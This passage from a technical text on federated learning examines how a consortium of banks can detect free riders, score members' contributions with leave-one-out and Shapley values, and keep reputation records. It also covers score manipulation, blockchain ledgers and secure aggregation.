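A coordinator can also look for signs that a member has trained at all. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, introduced the idea of free-rider attacks on federated learning and proposed a detector that looks for anomalous updates. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, point out that a simple check on the server, such as measuring the length of the update, catches a member that returns the model unchanged.

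Disguised free riding is harder to detect. A member can send an update that resembles recent changes to the shared model. If those changes have been improving the model, the update may also lower the validation loss, so requiring a minimum contribution is not a reliable defence.

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists a lack of data, privacy concerns and insufficient computing power as reasons for free riding. These problems can arise after a member joins. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, adds that a change in budget, priorities or competition can lead an honest organisation to stop training. Members cannot tell from their contracts with each other whether training takes place.

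In Nakamura's method, each member reports how often each parameter in one layer of the model changed by more than the average amount while the member trained it. The coordinator uses past shared models to work out what an imitator's report would look like, then looks for members whose reports resemble it. It also compares members' reports with each other to catch free riders who disguise themselves in other ways.

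Nakamura tested the method with ten members, one of which trained honestly for two rounds and then began free riding. Across four datasets, even and uneven splits of the data, and five kinds of free riding, the average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. The exception was 0.86, on census records split unevenly between members. In one of the five repetitions, an honest member's report resembled an imitator's, and the method flagged it. With an earlier method, which added up each member's reports over all rounds, two honest rounds at the start were often enough to hide free riding on handwritten digits until training ended.

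*FRIDA* (2024) checks whether an update came from training on real data by using privacy attacks, which infer facts about the training data from the update. A bank might reasonably object to a coordinator running such attacks on its updates.

A member can also free-ride by training on almost no data. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, simulated five members, one of which duplicated a tiny dataset until it was as large as the others'. Their contribution score needs no validation data. It measures how evenly a member's update to the model's last layer is spread over the classes, on the theory that varied data produce a more even spread. Simple outlier tests on the scores detected the free rider reliably in the middle and late stages of training, but missed it more often early on and sometimes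 flagged honest members.

This score would not help the fraud consortium. In a standard model with two possible answers, training subtracts from the last-layer parameters for "legitimate" whatever it adds to those for "fraud", so every update has the same spread and gets the same score. Ukaye and colleagues also judged their scores against the accuracy each member could reach alone. A bank that has seen only forged invoices might do badly alone but still add a great deal to the group.

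### Free riding without intent

Many members that contribute little have trained as agreed. LinkedIn raised this problem in 2022 with a group of developers working on federated learning, and TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning project, published the notes. LinkedIn was mainly interested in unintentional free riding among businesses, in which a participant with too little data, or data that did not help with training, might dilute the benefit for everyone else.

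LinkedIn was considering anomaly detection, which compares each participant with the majority. According to the notes, this works if the problem affects only a minority of the data, but is harder to apply to participants that contribute "garbage data". The other proposal was to train several federated models, with and without a given participant, see which models made progress, and exclude participants on that basis.

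This is RONI applied to a whole training run. With five banks, it takes six full training runs, one with all the banks and five that each leave out a different bank. Training also involves chance, so the consortium might have to repeat each run to tell a small contribution from luck. The notes describe a proposal and report no results.

### Leave-one-out contribution and the Shapley value

LinkedIn's proposal amounts to measuring each participant's leave-one-out contribution. Let N be the set of all members and v(S) the accuracy of a model trained by a group S. The contribution of member i is

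leave-one-outᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

A positive number now means benefit, the opposite of the impact score.

This measure fails when members have similar data. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.5 with no data and 0.8 with data from member A, member B or both. Removing either member alone leaves the accuracy at 0.8, so each member's contribution is 0. If the consortium excluded every member with a contribution of 0, it would remove both and the accuracy would fall to 0.5.

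Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning*, explain that leave-one-out treats every member as the last to join. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, instead averages a member's contribution over every order in which the members could join. For n members, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of members in the group. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

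A and B can join in only two orders. In each, the first to join raises the accuracy by 0.3 and the second adds nothing. Each member's average contribution is therefore 0.15, and the two averages add up to the total gain of 0.3.

If a free rider, C, joins and never changes the accuracy of any group, all three members have a leave-one-out contribution of 0, but the Shapley values are 0.15 for A, 0.15 for B and 0 for C. In this example, the Shapley value distinguishes a redundant member from a useless one, which RONI and leave-one-out cannot do.

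*On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Shapley value is the only method that meets four fairness conditions at once. The values add up to the total gain, members with identical effects get equal values, a member that never helps gets zero, and values calculated for two measures of performance can be added together. These conditions don't stop a member from increasing its share by joining under two names. If A does this, and each name has enough data to reach 0.8 alone, there are three interchangeable members with values of 0.1 each, so A gets 0.2 in total and B gets 0.1.

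### The cost of exact values and how to reduce it

An exact calculation requires a model for every possible group of members, including the group with no members. Five banks require 32 models, and each new member doubles the number. Training them all from scratch is rarely practical, so researchers use three main shortcuts.

The first method reuses updates. The coordinator trains the shared model once, and in each round builds a model for every group of members from the updates it has already received. With five banks and 10,000 validation transactions, this takes 320,000 predictions per round, compared with 60,000 for RONI. A small consortium could run that many. But the result differs from that of separate training runs, because every update after the first round starts from a model that all the members have helped to train.

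The coordinator can also sample some of the possible orders. This saves a lot of work when there are many members, but a small sample can be unfair. In the example with A and B, sampling only the order in which A joins first would give A 0.3 and B nothing. Chen and colleagues recommend balancing the sample so that each member appears equally often in each position.

Finally, the coordinator can skip calculations that would barely change the result. *GTG-Shapley* (2021), a widely used method, combines all three shortcuts. According to Pejo and colleagues, it ignores rounds in which the shared model hardly improved, samples orders so that each member appears near the front equally often, and stops partway through an order once further members add little. Stopping early could hurt a member with rare data, because a small effect on overall accuracy is easy to mistake for no effect.

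### Scores that change with the aggregation rule

Even with honest members, the scores depend on how the coordinator combines updates. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (Geimer, Fiz and State, 2024) compared eight aggregation rules in more than 20,000 training runs, with three or five members and no attackers. It treated each member's share of the data as that member's true contribution. No rule was consistently the most accurate, and when members' datasets differed greatly in size, rewards differed between rules by more than 10% on average. When the datasets were almost equal in size, giving every member the same score was more accurate than calculating Shapley values under any rule.

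Two years later, the same team proposed a remedy in *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026). The method trains the model 30 times, picks one of five aggregation rules at random in each round, and averages the resulting scores. Compared with single runs of eight different rules, the scores varied less in 94% of 324 scenarios, and their average was closer to the members' shares of the data in 85%. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of rules, since the five exclude Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, which work quite differently from the rest. Data size is also a poor standard for a fraud consortium, because a million routine payments may improve the model less than 50 forged invoices would.

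Pejo and colleagues tested whether scores reflect the quality of the data. They gave five members similar photographs and randomly reassigned a growing share of the labels, from none for the first member to all for the fifth. They compared Shapley values, calculated with the shortcuts of *GTG-Shapley*, with a simpler score based on how closely the direction of each update matches that of the combined update. The table gives averages over ten repetitions, scaled so that the five members' scores add up to 1.

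| Labels reassigned at random | Shapley value, plain average | Direction score, plain average | Direction score, Krum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.203 | 0.215 | 0.188 |
| 25% | 0.193 | 0.213 | 0.190 |
| 50% | 0.197 | 0.206 | 0.192 |
| 75% | 0.218 | 0.193 | 0.219 |
| 100% | 0.189 | 0.173 | 0.212 |

The member with 75% of its labels reassigned had the highest Shapley value. The differences between members were no larger than the usual variation between repetitions, so the Shapley values gave almost no information about data quality. The direction score ranked the members correctly under plain averaging, but under Krum it was highest for the two members with the worst labels. Krum adopts a single member's model, and four of the five members had corrupted labels.

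In another test, one member deliberately mislabelled its data. When the coordinator filtered updates with the method from *Zeno*, the attacker's Shapley value was 0.210, slightly above every honest member's. Pejo and colleagues suggest that robust aggregation can limit an attacker's influence so much that its update no longer looks harmful.

These results come from applying an approximation of the Shapley formula to noisy measurements of accuracy or loss. The formula can only divide up the gains that those measurements detect, so the results don't show that it is wrong.

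### Members that manipulate their scores

In *ACE* (2024), Xu, Jiang and colleagues presented the first attack designed to raise a member's contribution score without useful data. They simulated ten members and had the lowest-scoring one use the attack. In one experiment, on images from 200 classes, that member rose from last place to second. The attack deceived five scoring methods, including leave-one-out and a version of the Shapley value. The shared model's accuracy stayed within 1% of the best result, so a coordinator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the attack. Xu and colleagues also tried six countermeasures and found none adequate.

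Chen and Li (2026) summarise their 2025 paper on free riders that disguise their updates. Common scoring methods sometimes credited these members with about 15% to 20% of the total contribution. The free riders did not necessarily make the model worse in the short term. Chen and Li do not give the number of members in their summary, which matters because 20% would be an equal share in a consortium of five.

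Pejo and colleagues studied members who want to raise their own score or lower a rival's. They assumed a powerful attacker that could see the other members' updates before sending its own, which could happen if one member ran the server. In the third round of training on evenly split census data, an attacker that also knew the whole validation set more than tripled its leave-one-out score on average and roughly doubled its Shapley value.

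The manipulated updates also improved the shared model, so Pejo and colleagues question whether this counts as an attack. The attacker deserved its score by the measure the members had agreed on. But an update tailored to the validation set may improve the model much less for the banks' real customers, which is another reason to draw new validation examples after the updates arrive.

An attacker needed only 1% to 3% of the validation set to lower a rival's score, and the attack worked best when the rival had unusual data. But the attacker's own score always fell by more than the rival's. Repeating the attack over many rounds also made the shared model visibly worse, so ordinary monitoring should reveal the attack.

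### Contributions that accuracy does not measure

A member can also be useful in ways that an accuracy score doesn't measure. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) scored members' contributions separately for accuracy, equal treatment of different groups, tolerance of random noise in the inputs, and resistance to inputs altered to fool the model. The experiments used census records, photographs and film reviews, with four or 20 members.

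Members who did well on accuracy did not reliably do well on the other measures. With 20 members, the correlations between the accuracy score and the others were all below 0.1 in size, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. With four members, which is closer to the size of a consortium, 11 of the 16 correlations exceeded 0.1 in size, ranging from −0.39 to 0.31. The −0.39 came from photographs split unevenly between members, where those who helped accuracy most tended to make the model easier to fool.

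The scores varied a lot between repetitions, and noise alone can push a correlation towards zero, so the low correlations don't prove that the qualities are independent. They are still a good reason not to treat a member with a low accuracy score as useless. A consortium concerned about fraudsters who change their payments to avoid detection should measure resistance to such changes directly.

### Low scores and bad faith

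If the fifth bank's contribution score is close to zero over a whole training run, the bank may have stopped training, but at least three innocent causes would produce the same score.

The bank may be small. If it has 2,000 transactions and the other four have 200,000 each, it has about 11 frauds and 0.25% of the weight in the average, so removing it will hardly change the model, however carefully it trains. Its data may also be redundant, as with A and B, because another bank serves the same kind of customer. Or its labels may be poor. In the label-noise test, a member with entirely random labels had a Shapley value of 0.189, compared with 0.203 for the member with clean labels.

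The coordinator can rule out some of these explanations. A redundant bank still improves the model when the bank with similar data is left out of training, while a free rider adds nothing to any group. Checks like Nakamura's can suggest whether the bank trained, though they sometimes flag honest members. Telling careless labelling from deliberate mislabelling still requires an inspection of the bank's records.

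## Keeping scores over many rounds and acting on them

One bad score can be a fluke, but a bank that keeps getting bad scores deserves a closer look. Recording each bank's scores over many rounds lets the consortium act on a pattern instead of a single test.

For each member and round, the coordinator should store the impact score, the rejection threshold, the decision, and identifiers for the update, the model and the validation set. Nobody could later tell from the score alone whether a poor result came from the update or from a validation set that the consortium has since replaced. If the coordinator also saves the updates and models themselves, it can recalculate old scores when an auditor supplies new examples of forged invoices.

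Storing each update's score, not only whether it passed, also helps with noise. In an earlier example, an update raised the error rate by 0.5 percentage points, but with 100 validation examples its score had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If a member does the same damage in each of 100 rounds, its average score has a standard deviation of only 0.21 points, and the coordinator can detect the damage. This works only if the coordinator draws new validation examples each round. If it reuses the same 100, the same sampling error affects every score, and averaging removes much less of the noise.

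### Penalty points that fade

A simple rule for acting on the record resembles penalty points on a driving licence. Call it a flag when a member's impact score is above the rejection threshold. The coordinator rejects that update as before, and then calculates

record = 0.95 × previous record + flag

where flag is 1 if the member failed the test and 0 if it passed. Every member starts at 0. Old points fade by 5% a round, so a point loses half its value in about 14 rounds.

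The coordinator multiplies each member's usual weight by 1 − record/3, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. When a member's record reaches 3 points, its weight falls to zero and the coordinator suspends the member. A suspended member keeps sending updates, which the coordinator tests but does not use, and returns when its record drops below 1.

The table runs this rule for three members. It spaces the flags evenly to keep the arithmetic simple.

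| Member | Rounds with a flag | Record after each flag | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, flagged in 3% of rounds | 33, 66, 99 | 1.00, 1.18, 1.22 | Never suspended |
| Attacker, flagged in 20% of rounds | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 1.00, 1.77, 2.37, 2.84, 3.19 | Suspended in round 25 |
| Honest for 50 rounds, then flagged in 20% | 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 | 1.00, 1.77, 2.37, 2.84, 3.19 | Suspended in round 75 |

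The third member gains no advantage from behaving well at first, because a record cannot fall below zero and so clean rounds cannot build up credit against later flags. A rule based on a member's whole history would take much longer to suspend it. If the coordinator suspended members flagged in more than 15% of all rounds so far, the third member's 50 clean rounds would let it attack for about 150 rounds before being suspended.

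If either attacker stops attacking when the coordinator suspends it, its record drops below 1 after 23 more rounds. Some systems make trust harder to regain. In a simulation in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021), one participant turned malicious after 100 rounds of training. Its reputation fell quickly and settled at the level of the other malicious participants around round 260. A participant that reformed at the same time regained its reputation only slowly. Newcomers also started with no reputation, so a participant gained little by leaving and rejoining under a new name. Rejoining this way is less of a worry in a consortium, where everyone knows who the banks are.

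Fading lets a patient attacker get around the rule. If it attacks in every other round and gets one flag every ten rounds, its record never rises above 2.5, and it can continue indefinitely at reduced weight. Slower fading would catch this attacker but would also punish honest members for longer.

### How many flags justify expulsion

Expulsion needs stronger evidence than a temporary suspension. Suppose the test wrongly flags an honest bank in 3% of rounds, close to the error rate in the original spam experiments, and each round is independent of the others. The chance of at least one flag in 100 rounds is

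1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.952

A consortium that expelled members on their first flag would therefore expel an honest bank with a probability of 95%.

For a rule that requires at least ten flags, the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly j flags in 100 rounds, where p is the chance of a flag in any one round:

P(j) = [100! / (j! (100 − j)!)] · pʲ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ

The chance of expelling an honest bank is the sum of the probabilities for j ≥ 10 with p = 0.03. The chance of missing an attacker that the test flags in 20% of rounds is the sum for j ≤ 9 with p = 0.2.

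| Flags needed in 100 rounds | Chance of expelling an honest bank | Chance of missing the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95.2% | less than 0.001% |
| 5 | 18.2% | less than 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.23% |
| 15 | less than 0.001% | 8.0% |

A test that misses four attacks out of five can therefore support a very accurate rule, as long as its errors are independent. But an attacker takes 50 rounds on average to collect ten flags, and the coordinator accepts 40 of its updates in that time. An attacker that knows the rule could stop attacking after nine flags.

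An expulsion rule needs to state the number of rounds over which flags are counted. An honest bank will collect about 30 flags in 1,000 rounds, so a consortium with a lifetime limit of ten would almost certainly expel it. If the count restarts every 100 rounds, the bank's chance of expulsion over 1,000 rounds is about 0.9%.

Even an error rate of 0.09% matters if attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million banks are attackers. The ten-flag rule would expel about 998 of them and about 870 of the 999,000 honest banks, so nearly half of the expelled banks would be honest.

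### Errors that don't average out

A bank is much more likely to be expelled if the test is biased against its data. If the validation set has too few forged invoices and the test flags the fifth bank in 10% of rounds, the ten-flag rule has a 55% chance of expelling that bank within 100 rounds. If the test flags the bank in 20% of rounds, as often as it flags the attacker, the chance rises to 99.8%.

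Using average scores instead of flags doesn't help. In the earlier forged-invoice example, the bank's update had an impact score of +0.08 points because the validation set contained only five forged invoices. With noise of about 0.14 points per round, a single score of that size wouldn't concern the coordinator. Over 100 rounds, the noise in the average falls to 0.014 points while the average score stays at +0.08, almost six standard deviations above zero. Drawing new examples each round doesn't correct the bias if they come from the same source, with the same shortage of forged invoices.

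In the 2018 trial by Fung and colleagues, nine honest members failed the test in all 3,000 rounds, so any record built from those results would have marked them as harmful. A long record shows that a bank's bad scores are not due to chance, but not whether the bank or the test is at fault.

The details of the record can help the consortium decide what to investigate. If most of a bank's flags come from a few extra false alarms on ordinary payments, while its updates improve the detection of one rare fraud, the consortium should find more examples of that fraud before punishing the bank. It would miss this pattern if the record contained only a total.

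### Systems that use RONI to build reputation

Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*, come close to the impact record described here. Organisations that want a model trained, which they call task publishers, hire mobile devices as workers. A publisher tests workers' updates with RONI if their data are similar and with FoolsGold if they are not. It counts each round as a positive or negative interaction, and also counts a round as negative if the worker's computing time suggests that it did not train on all its data. The basic reputation formula is

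reputation = (1 − u) · α / (α + β) + γ · u

where α and β are the numbers of positive and negative interactions, u is the share of transmissions that fail, and γ sets how much benefit of the doubt a worker gets for those failures. With 18 positive and two negative interactions, u = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the reputation is 0.86. A fuller version gives recent interactions more weight. Publishers then combine their own opinion of a worker with those of other publishers, and hire only workers above a chosen threshold.

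Kang and colleagues simulated a worker that behaved well in six tasks to build up its reputation and then sent bad updates 80% of the time. Its reputation then fell, at first faster than in a version without the extra weights. A third scheme, which reacted more strongly to recent failures, eventually lowered the worker's reputation further, but Kang and colleagues warn that it can penalise good workers for honest mistakes.

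Their other experiment shows that a reputation system can easily treat unusual data as a fault. Ten workers trained a model on handwritten digits. Two were attackers, four had examples of every digit, and four "unreliable" workers had examples of only some digits. The model's accuracy improved as the publisher raised the reputation threshold and excluded more of the attackers and unreliable workers. In a fraud consortium, a bank whose data covers only some kinds of fraud would be in the unreliable group. Kang and colleagues recognise that RONI works poorly on non-IID data and call for better tests.

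A companion 2019 article by Kang and colleagues adds payment, using contract theory (the economic study of how to design offers when one side has private information) to attract reputable devices with good data. A consortium could similarly link a bank's share of the benefits to its record, but this would make errors in the record more serious.

*Biscotti* (Shayan, Fung and colleagues, 2018) uses RONI without a central server. In each round, a lottery picks a small committee of members, three by default. Each committee member tests the other members' updates on its own data, and an update needs a majority of the committee's votes to be accepted. Members start with a stake of 10 points and by default gain 5 when the system uses their update or lose 5 when the committee rejects it. A larger stake improves a member's chance in the lottery, so members with better records are more likely to judge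 the others' updates.

Shayan and colleagues tested Biscotti on credit card data with 48% of the members training on reversed labels. The model kept improving, while ordinary federated learning made no steady progress. Over 100 rounds, the honest members' share of the stake rose modestly, from 52% to 58%. Attackers who also lied when serving on the committee would have a majority on about 47% of committees at the start and about 38% at the end.

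The lottery can also reinforce a bias against unusual data. Members with typical data pass more tests, gain more stake and serve on more committees, where they judge updates by their performance on typical data. Shayan and colleagues acknowledge that committee members may be poorly qualified to judge some honest updates, and suggest matching members with judges who have similar data. They also say that Biscotti would make little progress if every member held data from a different class, and that it cannot stop backdoors or narrowly targeted attacks.

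*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) uses one reputation score to decide which members take part, how much weight their updates get and how much say they have in approving the model. Using a single score makes the system simpler, but if that score is biased, a bank can lose its influence over both the model and the tests.

### Reputation from other kinds of test

In *RepuNet* (Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues, 2025), members exchange models directly, without a blockchain, and each keeps its own record of the members it deals with. Instead of using RONI, each member scores the others on four things: how similar their model is to its own, how many parameters changed, how late the model arrived and how many messages they sent. It calculates a new reputation as a weighted sum of past reputations and the current score, and can then average this with its neighbours' opinions. It discards models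 from senders below a threshold and weights the rest by reputation. Excluded members stay connected and can recover by behaving well.

In tests with up to 25 members and non-IID data, RepuNet had F1 scores above 0.95 on handwritten digits but only about 0.76 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Two of its four measures can detect problems that RONI would miss, such as a member that floods the others with messages. But none of the four shows whether an update improves the model, so a bank with a rare type of fraud may get a low score for being different from the other members.

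*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) also avoids validation data. In this system, a member gains reputation when its updates agree with those of the group. Each round, the old reputation carries most of the weight in the new one, up to 0.95. At the end of a training task, a second rule makes reputation easier to lose than to gain. For example, a reputation of 0.8 might rise to 0.81 after a good task but fall to 0.56 after a bad one.

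They also attached their reputation model to other defences. The scores closely followed how often each defence caught attackers and wrongly rejected honest members. Errors in the test therefore carry over into the reputation scores, and an attacker that the test never detects will gain trust just as an honest member does. Bouchiha and Blanc criticise earlier systems for this, and designed their own filter to make such attackers easier to catch. But like RepuNet, it may penalise an honest bank for being different.

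### What a shared ledger protects

Many of these systems store reputations on a blockchain, a ledger that several parties hold copies of. Each block of entries includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the block before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the hashes no longer match and other holders can detect the change. In a consortium blockchain, only approved organisations can add blocks. Kang and colleagues have publishers sign their opinions of workers before storing them, so a publisher cannot later deny what it recorded or change it unnoticed.

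*Blockchain-empowered Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, found that some systems calculate these reputations only from the accuracy of a member's model on test data, while others also use ratings by other members. The ledger in *Blockchain for Federated Learning in the Internet of Things* (2025) stores a weighted combination of a member's past score and its model's current accuracy. Members with low scores get less weight.

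A ledger protects the history of scores but can't make them correct. Suppose the coordinator tests the fifth bank's update on a validation set without forged invoices and records a score of +0.08. Five identical copies of that entry prove what the coordinator recorded and when, but not that the update was harmful. A coordinator can also record a false score, or leave out a round unless the rules require an entry for every member.

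Another bank would need the update, the model and the validation examples to check a score. *Biscotti*'s ledger stores the combined update for each round, along with the members' stakes and the committee's signatures. It doesn't store individual updates in readable form, because they could reveal private data. A member can confirm that the committee approved an update, but cannot repeat the test from the ledger alone.

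*ScaleSFL* (Madill, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) keeps the models outside the ledger. It divides members into subgroups called shards, each with its own ledger. A member submits an update by providing a link to the file and a hash. Reviewers in its shard download the file, check that it matches the hash and can then run RONI on their own data. If enough of them approve, the link and hash go on the ledger. Anyone who can still get the file can later confirm that it is the one the reviewers approved.

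ScaleSFL lets each group choose its test, and Madill and colleagues recommend RONI only for IID data because it may wrongly reject honest updates otherwise. Their experiments measured speed and model accuracy, and processing capacity grew in proportion to the number of shards. The experiments included no malicious members, so they don't show whether the system catches attackers. ScaleSFL records which updates passed but doesn't give members a lasting score.

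Simulations of blockchain systems can make the ledger look more effective than it is. In the simulation in *Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain* (2023), 20% of the members were malicious. Their reputations fell to zero within 100 rounds and the system excluded them, but auditors had to detect the bad updates first, and the ledger only stored the results.

Storing the record on a blockchain can also slow training. Biscotti took 50 minutes to train a digit classifier with 100 members, compared with six minutes for ordinary federated learning, though it spent most of that time testing updates. Five banks that know each other may not need a blockchain. The coordinator could sign each round's results, include a hash of the previous round's, and send every bank a copy. If the coordinator later changed an entry, the banks could show that the entry no longer matched their copies.

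### Scores that go out of date

A correct score can become wrong as the model changes. *Does the Trust Boundary Hold over Time?* (Xu, 2026) studies this problem in a benchmark that simulates 13 health-care sites over 600 rounds of training. Each site keeps its own model and decides which parts of other sites' models to mix into it. As in RONI, a site compares its model's loss with and without the addition. It then accepts the addition, rejects it or waits for more evidence. The benchmark simulates patient outcomes with known probabilities, so Xu could calculate whether each addition really helped.

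Xu compared two versions of the test, one using the site's model from the start of the exchange as a fixed baseline and the other using the site's current model. By round 600, sites with the fixed baseline had accepted 29% of the additions that would harm their current models, compared with 2% for sites with the current baseline. But sites with the current baseline accepted only 36% of the additions that would have helped the starting model, compared with 77% for sites with the fixed one.

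A model with one parameter shows why the fixed baseline fails. Suppose the parameter starts at 0 and should be 1, and the loss is half the squared distance from 1. Another site's model has the value 2.5, and each addition moves the parameter halfway towards it. The first addition moves it to 1.25 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.03. The second moves it to 1.875 and raises the loss to 0.38. The addition would still pass a test against the starting model every time.

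A different problem with the current baseline is that it can make a useful partner look useless over time, because once a site has learned what another site has to offer, further additions hardly improve its model. Honest banks also look useless late in training if the coordinator requires a minimum benefit each round.

Xu's results also support collecting evidence over many rounds. A version of the test that used only one round's evidence accepted nothing, because the effects were too small to confirm. The version that accumulated evidence protected every group of honest sites on average, even when five of the 13 sites were attackers. However, this result covers only one type of attack on one simulated federation, and the test was less reliable with language models. After 100 rounds, sites using the current baseline accepted 43% of harmful additions, and sites using the fixed baseline accepted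 60%.

Because neither baseline was enough, Xu added a final audit on patients that the earlier tests had not used. A site adopted its federated model only if the audit showed with high confidence that the model was better than the one the site could train alone. With 5,000 audit observations per model, sites adopted 65% to 72% of the federated models. None of these was worse than the local model on the population the audit sampled, and the sites kept 98% of the total improvement.

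The audit also looked for accepted additions that had become harmful. With the fixed baseline, 1,851 of the 7,958 additions still in use at the end harmed the final models. The audit found 691 of them with 5,000 observations and 1,513 with 20,000, and it never reported a helpful addition as harmful. A similar audit for the banks would set aside transactions that the coordinator never uses for impact scores and test the finished model on them, regardless of the members' records.

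## Measuring impact when members' updates are kept secret

To keep a record for each bank, the coordinator has to test each bank's update separately. But updates can reveal private data. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which attackers reconstructed training examples from the updates computed on them. A consortium may therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates, but RONI cannot run on the sum alone.

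### How masks cancel in the sum

Suppose banks A, B and C have updates of 2, 3 and 5. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one bank adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12.

| Bank | Update | Masks | Number sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | +40 (with B), +15 (with C) | 57 |
| B | 3 | −40 (with A), +70 (with C) | 33 |
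| C | 5 | −15 (with A), −70 (with B) | −80, which wraps to 20 |

The numbers the banks send add up to 110, which wraps to 10, the sum of the three updates. The coordinator learns nothing from bank A's 57, because with other random masks the same update could have produced any number from 0 to 99. The banks learn slightly more. C can subtract its own 5 from the total to get the sum of A's and B's updates, and if B tells C its update, C can work out A's.

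The coordinator now has only the old model and the new one. Each bank also has its own update, which it can add to the old model or subtract from the new one. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bank can therefore calculate its own leave-one-out score, but that nobody else can check it.

Rejecting an update is also a problem because it can reveal that update. If the coordinator has the sum for all three banks and then gets the sum without C, it can subtract the second from the first to find C's update.

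### Testing overlapping groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) borrows a method from medical screening, where a laboratory tests pooled samples to save work. The coordinator puts the members into overlapping groups and receives one combined model per group through secure aggregation. It then tests each model and uses the failures to work out which members to remove.

In one of their examples, five members form two groups. Call them A, B and D, and B, C and E. If the tests make no errors, the possible results include these:

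| Harmful members | First group | Second group | Simplest explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Pass | Pass | Nobody |
| A | Fail | Pass | A or D |
| B | Fail | Fail | B |
| A and C | Fail | Fail | B, which is wrong |

Two tests cannot identify every lone attacker, because they have only four possible results and there are six cases to distinguish (no attacker, or one of five members). Three tests are enough if they cover the groups ABDE, ACD and BCD, because each member then belongs to a different combination of groups.

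Using more groups reduces privacy. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that their method is as private as secure aggregation among r members, where r is the smallest number of members whose updates remain when the coordinator adds and subtracts group totals. With the two groups above, r is 3, but with the three groups it is 2, because subtracting the third total from the second leaves only A's update minus B's.

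The sum of all members' updates, which the coordinator needs for the shared model, counts as another group. In the two-group example, adding the two group totals and subtracting the sum of all five updates leaves B's update. The banks could avoid this by computing new updates after the test, although a bank's updates in successive rounds may be similar.

Xhemrishi and colleagues tested FedGT with 15 members, some of whom mislabelled their data. They report that it missed few attackers, raised few false alarms and reduced the success of targeted attacks much more than a robust aggregation rule based on the geometric median did. The method does not work when every group contains an attacker, because every group then fails its test and FedGT flags all the members.

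### Inferring quality from changing groups

If different members take part in each round, the coordinator can learn about each member's effect on accuracy without running extra tests. Suppose members' effects simply add up, and accuracy changes by +3 points when A and B train, 0 when A and C train, and −1 when B and C train. The only solution is +2 for A, +1 for B and −2 for C, so C is harmful.

Real training is less tidy, partly because improvements shrink over time. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, therefore compare neighbouring rounds using three rules:

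- Everyone in a round that improved the model more than the previous round gains a point.
- Everyone in a round that improved it less than the next round loses a point.
- Everyone in a round that made it worse loses a point.

One attacker in a federation of five members, with two training per round, reversed its updates. After 100 rounds, its average score was between −28 and −31, depending on the task and model, while honest members averaged −3 to −5. A free rider that sent zeros scored between −13 and −25. The method was much weaker in larger federations. With 100 members and ten training per round, a lone attacker scored only 1.4 to 5 points below the honest members.

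The coordinator needs a small validation set but no extra cryptography. However, the members in these experiments had similar data, so the results don't show how a bank with a rare type of fraud would score. The method also needs the groups to change between rounds, but all the members of a consortium usually train in every round. Groups of two would defeat the purpose of secure aggregation, since each bank could subtract its own update from the total to find the other's. Groups of three would leave two of the five banks idle in every round.

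Pejó and colleagues regard their method as evidence of a privacy leak, because members who rely on secure aggregation may not expect the coordinator to learn whose data are poor.

### Members that score everyone else

Pejó and Jaramillo Velez proposed in 2025 that each member report how much all the others contribute together. A member hospital uses its own test data to compare the full model with the old model plus its own update. Its score is the sum of the other hospitals' reports, so its own report doesn't affect its score.

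In the invented example below, the full model is 90% accurate at every hospital. The last column shows what happens if C falsely reports that the others added nothing.

| Hospital | Accuracy with its update alone | Reported gain from the others | Score | Share of total | Share if C reports 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 85% | 5 | 30 | 43% | 33% |
| B | 80% | 10 | 25 | 36% | 17% |
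| C | 70% | 20 | 15 | 21% | 50% |

C's own score stays at 15, but its rivals' scores fall, and C moves from the smallest share to the largest. In their 2026 version, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that members can lower each other's scores, and suggest checking for outliers or using a median. Their version also rescales the scores to a fixed total, so a member that lowers its rivals' scores raises its own rescaled score.

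If all members use the same test data, the 2025 score ranks them by how well the model does with each update alone, as in the table. A bank that has seen only forged invoices could come last, for the same reason it can fail an add-one test. The 2026 version reduces this problem by adding a comparison that works like a leave-one-out score.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested that version with nine members on three medical image datasets and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.89 to 0.95 with approximate Shapley values, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out. These figures assume that members report honestly. The extra computation is small, but every member needs a copy of the test set and could train on it.

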